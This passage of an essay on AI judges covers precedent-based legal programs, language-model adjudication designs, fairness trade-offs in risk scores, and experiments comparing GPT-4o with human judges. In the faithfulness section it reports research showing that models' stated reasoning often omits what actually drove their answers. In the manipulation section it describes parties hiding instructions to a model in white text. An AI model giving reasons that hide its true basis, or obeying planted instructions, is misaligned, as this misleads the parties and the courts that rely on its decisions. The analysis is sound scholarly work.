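Appeals are difficult for two reasons. First, a person may be unable to get even a simple mistake corrected. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a model prisoner after twenty-six years in custody, was denied parole because of an inaccurate risk score that was almost impossible to challenge. The second difficulty would remain even if the system were completely open. If the forest-fire driver wins her appeal, and the higher court rules that escaping a fire is a reasonable excuse, that decision legally binds every lower court. But because it is only one row among thousands in the training data, it will hardly change the AI judge's weights unless an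 engineer intervenes.

### Arguing from precedents

Lawyers can use a single precedent because they argue from it. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that argued from precedents in American trade secret disputes. *Compare and Contrast*, an early paper on HYPO, explains that the program justified conclusions by comparing and contrasting cases. HYPO had only 33 cases, far too few for statistics.

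HYPO described each case along up to thirteen "dimensions", such as how many outsiders had learned the secret. Most dimensions ran from a point that strongly favoured one side to a point that strongly favoured the other. The program then produced an argument in three steps, which would go like this for our driver (the precedents are invented):

1. **Cite.** The driver relies on a case in which a court excused a man who was speeding because his wife was in labour.
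2. **Respond.** The prosecutor points out that the man was forty minutes from the nearest ambulance, while this driver was ten minutes from one. The prosecutor also cites a father who was fined for speeding with a feverish child when an ambulance was close by.
3. **Rebut.** The driver replies that the feverish child was in no danger, whereas her son was losing blood. She adds a case in which a court excused a driver even though an ambulance was near, which shows that this weakness need not be fatal.

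Ashley and Vincent Aleven later built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It replaced most of the sliding scales with 26 factors. Each factor was either present or absent, and it always favoured the same side. CATO also grouped the factors under broader concerns, so that a student could play down a difference between two cases. For instance, the distance to an ambulance and heavy traffic might both belong under "waiting for help was dangerous", so the difference matters less if the precedent had one and the new case has the other. Bench-Capon notes a drawback of the simplification, which is that the person who prepares the case now decides at what point a fact starts to favour one side. In HYPO, the parties could have argued about that.

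Another descendant, CABARET, used rules until they no longer gave an answer, then turned to precedents. It dealt with tax deductions for home offices, but its method also fits the speeding statute well, because a program could apply a rule to the 50 km/h limit and use precedents to judge the excuse.

These systems show their actual reasoning, because their output is the arguments themselves, and HYPO left a person to choose between them. A new precedent takes effect as soon as somebody enters it, and an appeal can challenge how the program compared two cases. The weak point is the preparation, because somebody had to read every case and describe it by hand, and a party who influenced those descriptions would influence everything that followed. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which uses CATO's method to test language models, says the older systems needed extensive manual work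 of this kind.

### A language model that hears both sides

A language model can read the papers as they are. A sensible design for the speeding case might have five stages:

1. The camera record, the driver's statement and the hospital's letter go in without anyone reducing them to features.
2. The program searches a legal database and retrieves the statute and earlier decisions about reasonable excuses.
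3. The driver and the prosecutor submit arguments, and each answers the other.
4. The model drafts findings of fact, then reasons, then a result.
5. Another program looks up every case in the draft and compares the quotations with the originals, while a second model searches for arguments that the draft has failed to answer.

The American Arbitration Association's tool already has some of these stages, with a human arbitrator at the end. The last stage would probably have caught the invented authorities in the Quebec award.

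This design handles unexpected cases much better. It doesn't need a table column for the woman escaping the fire, because the model can read her account and compare it with cases about other dangers. It can also notice that the time in the hospital's letter is two hours before the camera's. But it still depends on what people submit, and it cannot inspect the road itself.

Consistency is harder to guarantee. A model may answer differently when somebody rewords the file or runs it a second time, and the model itself may change. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on eligibility rules with several layers of exceptions. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's score on one set of insurance cases rose from 96.6 to 100 per cent, although its name and the test had stayed the same. Even an improvement like this could give two drivers with identical cases different results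 a month apart, without anybody knowing why. A court could avoid this by keeping its own fixed copy of a model and announcing any replacement, as a legislature announces an amendment.

Running the model several times and taking the most common answer would not always help either. Simpson and colleagues took seven questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong and ran each ten more times. All seventy answers were wrong, though the model got most of these questions right a month later.

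#### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A language model will always supply reasons, and they usually read well, but they may not be what produced the result. Researchers call reasons faithful when they reflect how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. An AI judge could likewise fine our driver because of her address but cite only ambulance response times in its written reasons.

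Those models are old now, and the questions were not legal. There is less direct evidence from legal tasks. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide difficult appeals and noticed that a model occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning that seemed to favour the other. They did not count how often this happened. Simpson and colleagues also found fluent legal justifications that did not follow the structure of the rule.

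Human judges may be no better, if the realists are right about how they decide. But a court can test a model in a way that it could not test a human judge. The court can remove the bleeding from the file, leave everything else unchanged and run the case again. If the model still excuses the driver, the injury was not necessary to the result, even if the opinion lists it as a reason. The injury might still have been one of two sufficient reasons, so the court would have to try several changes. A court could run such tests routinely and give the results to both parties.

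#### How could a party manipulate it?

A judge should respond to good arguments without simply favouring the better advocate. To measure how well models manage this, Suttle and Lillis took fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the original judges had disagreed. Four language models of different ability wrote arguments for both sides, and twenty model set-ups acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if a judge ignored the quality of argument, each advocate would win about half the time.

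The measure of how much the choice between two advocates matters is the difference between their numbers of wins, divided by twice the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100 and the other wins 25, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

The advocates could sway every judge to some degree. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and over 90 per cent of the time. Giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case changed most of these results only slightly, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as content.

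Better lawyers presumably also win more often before human judges, so these numbers do not show that the models were too easily swayed. A low score is not always good either, since a judge that tossed a coin would score close to zero. Suttle and Lillis found signs that some of the less persuadable models could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

I would worry more about rehearsal.

Anyone with access to the same model as the court can test hundreds of drafts on it and submit the one that wins most often, which is impossible with a human judge. D'Amato thought it an advantage that both sides could run a case before going to court. With a language model, however, the side that can afford more attempts has the advantage, and a prosecutor's office can afford more than a driver with a small fine. A party might also hide an instruction to the model in a document, for example in white text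 on a white page. The court can strip out hidden text and keep its exact set-up secret, but secrecy makes the system harder to challenge.

An appeal to the same model would be of little use, because the model would probably repeat its mistake. Correcting a bad reason it gave may not be enough either, if that reason did not produce the result. The safest appeal is therefore a fresh decision by a person, or at least by a different system, with the full record of the first decision: the documents, the retrieved cases, the instructions and the version of the model. Appeals also have to be easy to make. According to Robohub, the legal scholar Harry Surden, discussing automatic copyright removals on sites such as YouTube, said that appealing should be as easy as getting something taken down.

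### Joining rules to a language model

Many current designs combine a language model with formal rules. In one, the model translates the statute into code once, people check the code, and an ordinary logic program then applies it to every case. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) does this for the article of the GDPR that sets out when an organisation may process personal data, with legal experts correcting the model's rules.

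Translating legal rules into code is still the difficult part. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 translated twenty German traffic rules about solid white lines. The best method had the model identify who must do what, describe the scene on the road, write the code and explain it. This got fifteen of the twenty rules right, compared with twelve for a more direct method. Describing the scene matters because traffic rules omit a lot, such as the fact that a solid line may separate a driver from oncoming cars. GPT-4.1 is well behind today's models, which may do better. But if the model mistranslates a rule and the checkers miss the error, the system will apply the same wrong rule to every driver.

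Simpson and colleagues, whose company sells a system of this type, argue that such systems move uncertainty from individual decisions to the writing of the rules, where people can inspect it. Their system agreed with the expected answer in all 225 of their own test cases, but they acknowledge that this follows from applying the written rules exactly. A more informative test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, and the system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading language models. In a pilot on British immigration cases, it prepares assessments for solicitors, who make the decisions.

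In another arrangement, the language model turns the facts of each case into formal statements, and a logic program applies the law to them. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) uses this method to calculate a taxpayer's tax. For our driver, the model would extract from the file a speed of 62, an injured child and a journey to hospital, and the logic program would apply the speed limit. Somebody or something would still have to decide whether the excuse was reasonable. If the language model did so, that part of the decision would have all the problems of a language model acting alone.

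The table compares the designs on the questions that matter to our driver.

| | Hand-written rules | Statistical prediction | Argument from precedents | Language model | Rules with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do facts enter? | A person answers questions | A person or program fills in fixed features | An analyst describes each case | The model reads the parties' documents | The model turns documents into formal statements |
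| Who or what applies "reasonable excuse"? | The person at the keyboard, or a rule of thumb | The pattern of past decisions | A person, using comparisons with precedents | The model | A person or the model |
| Do like cases get like results? | Yes, if people answer alike | Yes, if the recorded features match | Same descriptions give the same arguments | Not reliably; wording and updates can matter | Yes for the rules, less reliably for the excuse |
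| Are the stated reasons the real ones? | Yes | The weights are real but are not legal reasons | Yes for the arguments; a person makes the choice | Not always | Yes for the rules, uncertain for the excuse |
| How could a party manipulate it? | False answers | Producing the features it rewards | Influencing the descriptions | Skilled advocacy, rehearsal, hidden instructions | Misleading documents, or influence over the code |
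| What can an appeal challenge? | An input or a line of code | An input; the weights are hard to dispute | A description or a comparison | The whole decision, before a different decider | The facts, the code or the judgment about the excuse |

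## What should an AI judge be built to aim at?

Before anyone can train or test an AI judge, someone has to decide what counts as a right answer. For the driver who was rushing her bleeding son to hospital at 62 km/h, the right answer could be the result a judge would in fact reach, the result the statute and precedents require, or the result with the best moral justification within the law. In most speeding cases these are the same, so a designer could aim at any of them and get good test scores. They differ mainly in unusual cases, where mistakes are also hardest to notice.

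### Three versions of "correct"

An AI judge is easiest to build if it aims to predict how human judges rule, because old case files supply both the training data and the test. Engineers can hold back some cases and count how often the system agrees with the judge. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sketches a design in which a language model turns each precedent into numbers and a second program learns which cases ended in a finding of liability. Caputo would use it to check whether a human judge's ruling fits the trend of earlier ones, much as the Chinese warning software does.

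As with D'Amato's machine, a system that copied past judges' prejudices would still score well on such a test. Prediction is also an odd goal for whoever makes the final decision. A lawyer can sensibly ask what the judge will do, but a judge deciding whether an excuse is reasonable gets no help from a forecast of her own ruling.

Even an AI that perfectly copied today's judges would change the legal system, because people would react to it. The law review article *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* argues that no replacement can be equivalent to the present system, and that unintended consequences often come from people who were not the target of the change. For example, drivers might start collecting hospital records to influence the AI's decisions.

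To aim at the legal texts instead, designers could train the system on problems that legal experts have solved step by step from the statute and precedents. They could also instruct a language model to apply the words of the law and ignore its own view of the result. This respects the legislature's choices, but the texts don't settle how to apply phrases such as "reasonable excuse". A machine told to follow only the text would have to refuse the case, or make the choice itself and present it as a reading of the statute. Even a clear text may be unjust. If the statute had no exception for excuses, the driver would have to pay however good the excuse was.

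A system that aims at the best moral justification can deal with both problems. Its designers would write down principles for it to apply, or train it on decisions and reasons from people whose judgment they trust. But those people will disagree about hard cases, and there is nothing except their opinions to check the system's answers against. This aim also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the principles, and a clever enough judge can find a moral argument for almost anything.

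A designer would probably combine legal text, precedent and moral judgment, for example by telling the system to use them in that order and move to the next only when the previous one doesn't clearly settle the case. The system would still have to decide whether the text is clear, which is often what the parties are arguing about.

### Equitable and codified justice

Cost may determine what AI judges are built to aim at before anybody debates the question. The law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argue in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) that AI will change what people want from courts. They distinguish "equitable justice", in which a judge uses discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favours standard procedures and uniform results. Equitable justice is broader than equity, since a judge can use moral judgment without departing from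 a rule. Codified justice is older than AI. American examples include the federal sentencing guidelines and the tables officials use to decide disability claims.

Re and Solow-Niederman argue that AI makes codified justice even cheaper. Companies advertise speed and consistency, courts buy the software, and the public gets used to judging courts by those qualities. Human discretion then starts to look arbitrary. Eventually lawmakers may rewrite the law so that AI can apply it more easily. In American law, a murder conviction sometimes depends on whether the killer had a "malignant heart", a moral question that is expensive to litigate. Re and Solow-Niederman imagine a legislature replacing that test with something a computer can measure. A defendant's remorse might also become less important, because it rarely shows up in data.

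A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, compares this with video refereeing in football. Video generally settles whether a goal was scored, but it is only advisory for penalties and sendings-off, where fans expect decisions to reflect a sense of what the players deserve. The reviewer worries that video may gradually make those decisions follow the rulebook more closely too.

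The argument is a prediction, and the evidence is mixed. Judges in Kentucky had a standardised score that was easy to use, but they gradually returned to their old habits. The technology has also changed since 2019. A language model can read a letter of apology and discuss whether it sounds sincere, so individual treatment takes less effort than it did. But a court can still test a system for consistency much more easily than for mercy, and people who buy software tend to prefer qualities they can test.

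Re and Solow-Niederman consider several responses: experimenting cautiously, programming some discretion into the machine, dividing the work between machines and people, and having the government shape the market for such systems. They find the last most promising. It would at least involve a public body when a company decides what its product should aim at.

### Hercules and the training of language models

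The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should aim at moral justification, but within the limits of existing law. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he imagined an ideal judge called Hercules, who tests every possible decision first for fit with existing law and then for moral justification.

Suppose Hercules has to decide the speeding case and finds three precedents (all invented). One court excused a man whose wife was in labour. Another excused a driver with a choking passenger, even though an ambulance was near. A third fined a father whose feverish child was plainly in no danger. Hercules begins by proposing principles that might explain these results:

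1. Speeding is excusable only if no ambulance is near.
2. Speeding is excusable for childbirth and choking, and for nothing else.
3. Speeding is excusable if the driver reasonably believes that somebody will otherwise come to serious harm.
4. Speeding is excusable if the danger to the passenger really is greater than the danger to other people on the road.

The choking case rules out the ambulance principle. The childbirth-and-choking rule matches every result, but Hercules rejects it because it is an arbitrary list that states no principle of justice. He then checks the remaining two against wider areas of law, such as self-defence, where a reasonable mistake often counts in a person's favour.

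Hercules then asks which of the remaining principles shows the community's law in the best moral light. He considers both his own view of what justice requires and the community's, giving the community's less weight when a minority's rights are at stake. If he chooses the principle about reasonable belief, the driver wins as long as she had good reason to think an ambulance would come too late. If he chooses the comparison of dangers, he also needs to know how busy the road was.

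Caputo argues that Hercules's method resembles the training of language models. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns in an enormous body of text, which Caputo compares to fit. Developers then train it to prefer some answers to others. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and further training makes the preferred answers more likely. Caputo compares this to justification.

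The comparison between pretraining and fit is the weaker half of the analogy. As Caputo acknowledges, Hercules uses moral judgment even while testing for fit, whereas pretraining takes in nearly everything. Precedents also have an authority that web pages lack, because lower courts must follow the decisions of courts with power over them. An AI judge would therefore need to get its precedents from somewhere other than the general patterns in its training data.

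Anthropic's researchers tried replacing a detailed list of principles with one general instruction, roughly to do what is good for humanity. It worked surprisingly well, but specific principles gave them better control. They also warned that, under the general instruction, the model's interpretation of "good" would depend on its training data. An AI judge instructed to "be just" would have the same problem with the word "just".

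Dworkin had a version of this problem too. He conceded that judges develop their own working idea of the law, so that many of their decisions are "a matter of feel or instinct". That may be tolerable when thousands of judges have different instincts and can overrule one another, but a single model that decided every case would apply the same instinct everywhere.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distrusts general principles for a related reason. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman by reasoning from the public welfare. Sunstein believes Holmes let a very general principle decide the case without testing it against narrower ones. He thinks judges should mostly compare cases, because people can often agree that a driver deserves to be excused without agreeing on why.

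Researchers at the University of Washington have proposed training AI systems on such agreements. Experts pick out the features of a case that matter, a language model writes variations, and members of the public judge them. For the speeding statute, the model might vary how far away the nearest ambulance is, from two minutes to forty, and people would judge when the excuse becomes reasonable. The method is weakest in its choice of features, because any two cases are alike in countless ways and someone has to decide which ones matter. Caputo proposes that the public choose general principles and then decide concrete cases to show what they meant by them. This seems better than using principles or cases alone, though it would take very many people to cover even traffic law.

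### When two kinds of fairness conflict

The system will make mistakes whatever its target, and its designers have to decide who bears them. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants will reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 will. The court makes two reasonable demands. A flag should mean the same thing in both groups, so 80 per cent of the people flagged in each should go on to reoffend. The software should also miss the same share of reoffenders in each group, 20 per cent.

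| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders missed (20%) | 10 | 4 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Everyone flagged, if 80% are reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| All non-reoffenders | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who would never have reoffended is four times as likely as a similar person in group B to be flagged. The software did exactly what the court asked, and this disparity can arise without anyone being prejudiced.

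Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

```
FPR = p / (1 − p)  ×  (1 − PPV) / PPV  ×  (1 − FNR)

p    share of the group who reoffend
PPV  share of flagged people who reoffend
FNR  share of reoffenders the software misses
FPR  share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags
```

The formula follows from counting. The software correctly flags a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the fraction it flags by mistake, and dividing by 1 − p gives the share of non-reoffenders it flags, which is the FPR. The FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but p differs, FPR must differ too, unless the software never flags anyone by mistake.

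A court can equalise the rates of wrongful flags only by giving up something else. It could lower group A's rate to 5 per cent and keep flags equally reliable, but the software would then miss 80 per cent of group A's reoffenders. Or it could let group B's rate rise to 20 per cent and keep missing the same share of reoffenders in both groups. Then only half of the people flagged in group B would be reoffenders, compared with 80 per cent in group A, and a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret a flag.

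In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis. It found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both were right. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a rating that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal errors. Equalising the rates of wrongful high-risk ratings while keeping the reliability equal would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

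The arithmetic relies on reoffending figures that are doubtful. The data show only who was caught, and Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will be too high. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this to challenge the common view that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. When they made a model flag Black and other defendants at similar rates, its measured accuracy fell by about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 4.5 per cent for the others. They argue that this is not a real loss, because the model was measured against biased arrest records.

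They are right that a worse match with arrest records need not mean a worse prediction of crime. But as they also say, there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, so nobody can show that the adjusted model predicts crime better. The designers chose the wrong target, probably because they had data for it.

Adding more fairness criteria would not remove the need to choose among them. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist can certify a system as fair, although approximate fairness is possible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the criterion to the decision. When a flag only leads to a second look, equal rates of missed cases across groups may matter most, but when it leads to detention, equal rates of wrongful flags matter more.

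*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds a partial way around the impossibility result. People respond to how a system treats them, so the right incentives could in theory equalize the groups' rates of offending. In some cases, however, this works only if the stakes differ between groups. A criminal court could hardly set different penalties for different races to meet a statistical standard of fairness.

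The formula applies to anyone who sorts people into high and low risk, including human judges. A judge who does so by intuition makes the same trade-off without knowing it. Software makes the trade-off visible, which is an advantage, but somebody then has to decide deliberately how to make it.

### Who may choose the target?

In a democracy, the legislature is the obvious body to decide what an AI judge should aim at. Solum notes that legislatures already hand over much of their work to regulatory agencies, some of them deliberately independent of elected politicians. American law allows this if Congress gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Solum argues that if a statute can make an agency's rules legitimate, a similar statute should be able to make a machine's rules legitimate. Some people think independent agencies are illegitimate too, but their objection is not specific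 to AI.

One weakness of the comparison is that an agency has people in it. Legislators can summon its head to explain a rule, and its staff can refuse an order or talk to a newspaper. A legislature that delegated to a machine would need substitutes for these checks.

"Reduce waiting times at the intersection" is an intelligible principle, but a legislature that enacted only "decide cases correctly" would leave engineers to choose whether the machine should imitate judges, follow the text or look for the best justification, and how to distribute its errors. In ordinary AI development, as Caputo notes, companies write the principles themselves. Anthropic once asked about a thousand people to help write an alternative list, and the resulting 75 principles overlapped by about half with the company's own. But the majority chose those principles, and courts exist partly to protect people whom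 the majority dislikes.

Letting the legislature or a ministry control the target creates its own danger. A government that wants different results from human judges has to replace them, persuade them or change the law in public. With an AI judge, it might only need to adjust an instruction to change the outcomes of pending cases overnight. At a minimum, any change to the target should go through the same public procedure as a statutory amendment and should not apply to cases already under way.

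Publication also matters because, as Solum warns, norms that exist only inside a trained network amount to secret law. Suppose a network has learned to reject almost every excuse when an ambulance was less than twelve minutes away. Drivers have to live under that rule, but no statute contains it and even the engineers may not know it exists. Publishing the network's millions of numbers would not reveal the rule.

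Solum is less troubled by secrecy about how a norm was made than by secrecy about the norm itself, because human legislatures also make backroom deals. He proposes designing the system so that its norms are public and preferably understandable. This is easier for a system like SAITA, which announces its traffic code before enforcing it, than for an AI judge that decides case by case. Human judges have unwritten rules too, as a realist might point out, but those rules vary from judge to judge, and a lawyer can challenge one by pointing to another judge who decides differently.

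Another objection is that a machine would add up costs and benefits and ignore what people deserve. Solum replies that critics say the same of human regulators, and that a trained network might conceivably acquire a sense of justice, though whether it could is a hard question.

### How would the law develop?

Human judges change even when the law doesn't. They grow older, live through events and retire, and their successors see things differently. Re and Solow-Niederman worry that an AI judge wouldn't change in these ways and that the law would become rigid. A court that kept a fixed copy of its model to treat drivers consistently would make the problem worse.

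Caputo points out that a model would have to account for how the law changes and when it should, and uses free speech cases to show what could be lost otherwise. In 1919 the US Supreme Court allowed the government to punish speech that created a "clear and present danger". In 1969, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, it moved to a test of whether the speech is likely to produce imminent lawless action.

A system built to predict judges could do more damage than freezing the law, because it could eliminate real disagreements among judges. Suppose human judges accept a certain excuse in 40 per cent of cases. A system that excuses drivers only when a human judge would be more than 50 per cent likely to do so will reject the excuse every time. After a few years the records will contain only rejections, and a new version trained on them will predict that the excuse always fails. The minority view will have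 disappeared, although nobody ever argued that it was wrong. The system could avoid this by accepting the excuse at random 40 per cent of the time, but then chance would decide which drivers were excused.

If the AI judges of ten courts learned from each other's decisions, one system's early mistake could quickly spread to the other nine. Their agreement would look like ten separate opinions, even though nine were copies of the first. Good ideas would spread just as quickly, and a sensible new exception for people escaping forest fires might reach every court in a day. The outcome would depend largely on whether each system examined the reasons for a decision or only counted how many courts had reached it.

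A language model instructed to find the best justification could depart from precedent, as the Wisconsin court did in *Wilcox*. That would allow the law to keep developing, but a private company's model would then decide when to overrule the courts. SAITA's random experiments suit traffic signs much better than prison sentences, because experimenting with sentences would mean giving some defendants longer terms to see what happened.

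A more modest arrangement would send a random share of ordinary cases to human judges and train later versions of the AI only on those cases. The data would continue to reflect what people think, including their disagreements. But the court would still have to pay for judges, and two drivers with the same excuse could get different results because one of them was assigned a human judge.

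## How do language models decide cases when tested against judges?

To compare an AI judge with human judges, researchers need both to decide the same case from the same papers. Real court records are poorly suited to this because published opinions leave out most of the evidence, most disputes settle before anyone writes an opinion, and a language model may have read the outcome during training. Legal scholars studying human judges had already made better material. Holger Spamann, first with Lars Klöhn and then with Daniel Klerman, gave American federal judges realistic case files and randomly varied a few details to see which ones changed the decisions. The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have since given those files to language models.

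### An appeal in a war crimes case

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) adapted a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the most senior officer in the Yugoslav army, had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding the forces' crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his support towards those crimes.

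The judges acted as the appeal court and had about an hour to uphold or reverse the conviction. They received the trial judgment, an agreed statement of facts, briefs from both sides, the tribunal's statute and one of two real decisions from earlier appeals. One decision held that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the other held that it was necessary, which supported reversal.

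The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A defendant's attitude after a war has little bearing on whether he aided crimes during it, so a formalist would treat the two alike.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran then ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

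| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The groups differed most over Horvat when the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld it every time and the students nearly always did, but most of the judges overturned it. Across both precedents, the judges upheld Vuković's conviction 93 per cent of the time and Horvat's 56 per cent. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character.

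Posner and Saran's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that GPT-4o is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. When the precedent was switched to one favouring reversal, GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions fell from 98 per cent to only 76 per cent. The students upheld about 60 per cent. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o tends to uphold convictions because appeal courts usually do, and its training text reflects that. Upholding a conviction despite the precedent was not necessarily a mistake, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding, which means that a judge would normally follow it but was free to disagree.

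The written reasons differed much less than the decisions did. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations and the judges in 61 per cent. The judges rarely discussed policy and GPT-4o never did, but 63 per cent of the students did. No explanation in any group mentioned sympathy. The judges' explanations therefore left out the one factor that seems to have influenced their decisions, much as the realists would expect. Three judges also wrote reasons that contradicted their own votes, which GPT-4o never did, though the judges were working under time pressure.

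One weakness of the comparison is that each row of the table rests on at most about ten judges. This is less of a concern because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a larger version with 299 judges in seven countries, in which the effect of precedent was again barely detectable. A bigger problem is that Horvat and Vuković differ in nationality as well as remorse, so the effect attributed to sympathy may partly be prejudice against Serbs.

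GPT-4o also worked from different materials than the judges did. The trial judgment ran to roughly 164,000 words, more than the model could take in at once, so it first summarised the judgment and the precedent and then decided from the summaries. Running one model 100 times is also not equivalent to asking 100 judges. When Posner and Saran later repeated the runs with the same settings, 24 of the 100 came out differently, although the overall pattern held.

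Posner and Saran also tested six other models, among them Gemini 3 Pro, o4-mini and Llama 4 Scout. All except GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than like the judges. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, and so did GPT-4.1 at one of its two settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that models able to read the full documents picked up hints that the summaries had removed. But they also report that the details about character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o had read in full. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the group, showed no sympathy effect, and its figures are close to those expected from a model that followed the precedent in both directions nearly every time.

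### Trying to prompt a realist

To see whether GPT-4o could be prompted to decide more like judges, Posner and Saran first asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to uphold in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so neither the precedent nor the defendant made any real difference. These predictions would be of almost no use to anyone trying to build an AI judge that forecasts human rulings.

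The researchers then told the model that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. The model mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it, writing in one run that these efforts "do not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". The only change was that the precedent stopped having an effect.

The most revealing attempt used "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers", a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five imaginary judges disagree about whether to convict a group of trapped cavers who killed and ate one of their companions. GPT-4o read the article and predicted that two of Fuller's judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. Posner and Saran then told the model to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the appeal itself. It upheld the conviction every time. When adopting the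 legal realist's philosophy, it discussed the realities of modern warfare at some length and used them to argue that the existing rule was a good one.

Telling GPT-4o that it was a subject in an experiment made no difference. Asking it to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court was right did produce a sympathy effect, which Posner and Saran consider a step closer to the judges' behavior. By their description, though, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, while the judges had tended to do the opposite.

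Posner and Saran's main explanation is that language models learn the official account of judging, from textbooks in which judges apply the law and from opinions that give legal reasons. Since judges who felt sorry for Horvat never wrote that down, training a model on more of their opinions would not teach it to feel or imitate that sympathy. Another possibility is that developers have trained the models to respect the law. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide a case unethically, it lectured them before agreeing, then surrounded its opinion with disclaimers. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters to designers because a company can change its own training more easily than it can change what judges publish.

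### A car accident between two states

The second experiment used a dispute over which state's law applies, instead of a war crimes appeal, which few judges ever hear. In 1977, D'Amato had picked out this kind of dispute as the best place to start with computers. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the case.

Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. The court has already valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, and Rodgers would have to pay about half himself. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other.

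Rodgers has since moved, and Parker sues him in his new state. In half the versions he has moved to Wyoming, where a rule requires the court to apply the law of the place of the accident. In the other half he has moved to South Dakota, where a standard requires the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann designed the file so that the state with the most significant relationship would be the one where both parties lived when the accident happened. They also varied which party deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. There are eight versions in all, because each of three details has two possibilities.

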